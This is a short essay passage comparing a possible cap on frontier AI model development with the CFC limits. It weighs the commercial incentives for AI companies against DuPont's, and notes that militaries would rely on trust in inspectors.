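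Makers of CFCs had other chemicals to sell, but frontier AI companies have no obvious replacement for a more capable model. They could keep selling existing models and specialised systems, and would save the cost of training new ones. If the limit applied to every competitor, none would lose customers to a better product, which was part of the appeal of CFC limits to DuPont. But DuPont could charge more for its new chemicals, while AI companies would have ageing models competing with free ones that were nearly as good. Armed forces would gain only the assurance that their rivals had stopped too, and they could rely on that only as far as they trusted the inspectors.
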